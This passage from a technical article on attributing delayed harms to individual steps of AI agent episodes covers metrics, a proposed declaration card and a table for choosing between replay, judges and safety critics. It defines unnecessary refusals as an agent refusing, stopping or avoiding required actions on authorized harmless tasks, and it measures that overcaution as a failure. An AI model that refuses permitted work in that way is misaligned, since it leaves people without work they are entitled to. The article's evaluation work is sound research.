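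3. **Task success** covers all tasks, including those with no dangerous option.
4. **Unnecessary refusals** need a definition that excludes ordinary incompetence. *AgentBoundary* (2026) counts a failure on an authorized, harmless task only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a required action although a safe one was available. It treats this as a diagnosis and doesn't let developers trade it against task success.

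Combining these into one score would hide the failures in the earlier table. The developers also need about 900 test episodes and several training runs per method to detect a fall in the harm rate from 5% to 2.5% with 80% probability. Planted causes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good result would still need to be confirmed on harms that occur naturally.

### What to declare

Two groups could run this test and still measure different things under the name "credit". Zhang proposes the CA-ID Card, a list of six declarations that should accompany any claim about credit assignment. For the retention example, it could look like this:

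| Field | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Unit and estimand (the quantity to estimate) | One step; the change in harm probability compared with a redraw from the policy |
| Effective state | Files, processes, clock, database and the model's context, restored from a snapshot |
| Intervention provenance | Actual reruns for suspicious steps, a critic's predictions for the rest |
| Downstream protocol | Current policy; independent random draws; a check for records under 30 days old after the nightly job |
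| Support and uncertainty | How often the agent takes each action; 20 continuations per state; 95% intervals |
| Optimization interface | Safety advantage mixed with an undivided uniform score, weight 0.8 on the increments |

The third field matters most when a method saves money by using predictions. Zhang asks for a comparison with exact replay on a shared set of steps, and considers a wrong sign enough to invalidate the claim. The control for the last field is a training run that uses the same model, data and number of episodes, and changes only how credit enters.

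The card also limits how strongly developers can word a claim. Zhang ranks restored replay as the strongest evidence, followed by comparisons of logged episodes under explicit assumptions, counterfactuals from a model, and predictions. A method at any level may improve training, but a critic's score alone doesn't show that the edit caused the loss.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether the developers can restore the environment, then on how often the harm occurs, how many extra runs they can do and how long the damage takes to appear. No published comparison has tested the methods on delayed harms, so the recommendations in the table are based on the calculations and the results on task success.

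| Can restore the environment? | Harm | Budget for extra runs | Delay | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rare | Small or moderate | Long | A judge lists suspicious steps and replay tests them |
| Yes | Rare | Large | Long, through files or services missing from the log | Replay from every step, or binary search if one large jump in risk is likely |
| Yes | Frequent | Large | Long | Replay on a sample of episodes, then a safety critic trained on the results |
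| Yes | Frequent | Small | Short | A judge, with replay of a sample to find consistent errors |
| No | Frequent | None | Any, if states recur and show the dangerous change | Comparison of actions from the same state, or hindsight ratios |
| No | Frequent | None | Long, and states rarely recur | A safety critic that sees changed files and settings, mixed with a uniform penalty |
| No | Rare | None | Long | A judge mixed with a uniform penalty, plus training on planted harms in a sandbox that can be restored |
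| Either | Frequent | None | One or two steps | Uniform spreading, or a penalty on the step where the damage appears |
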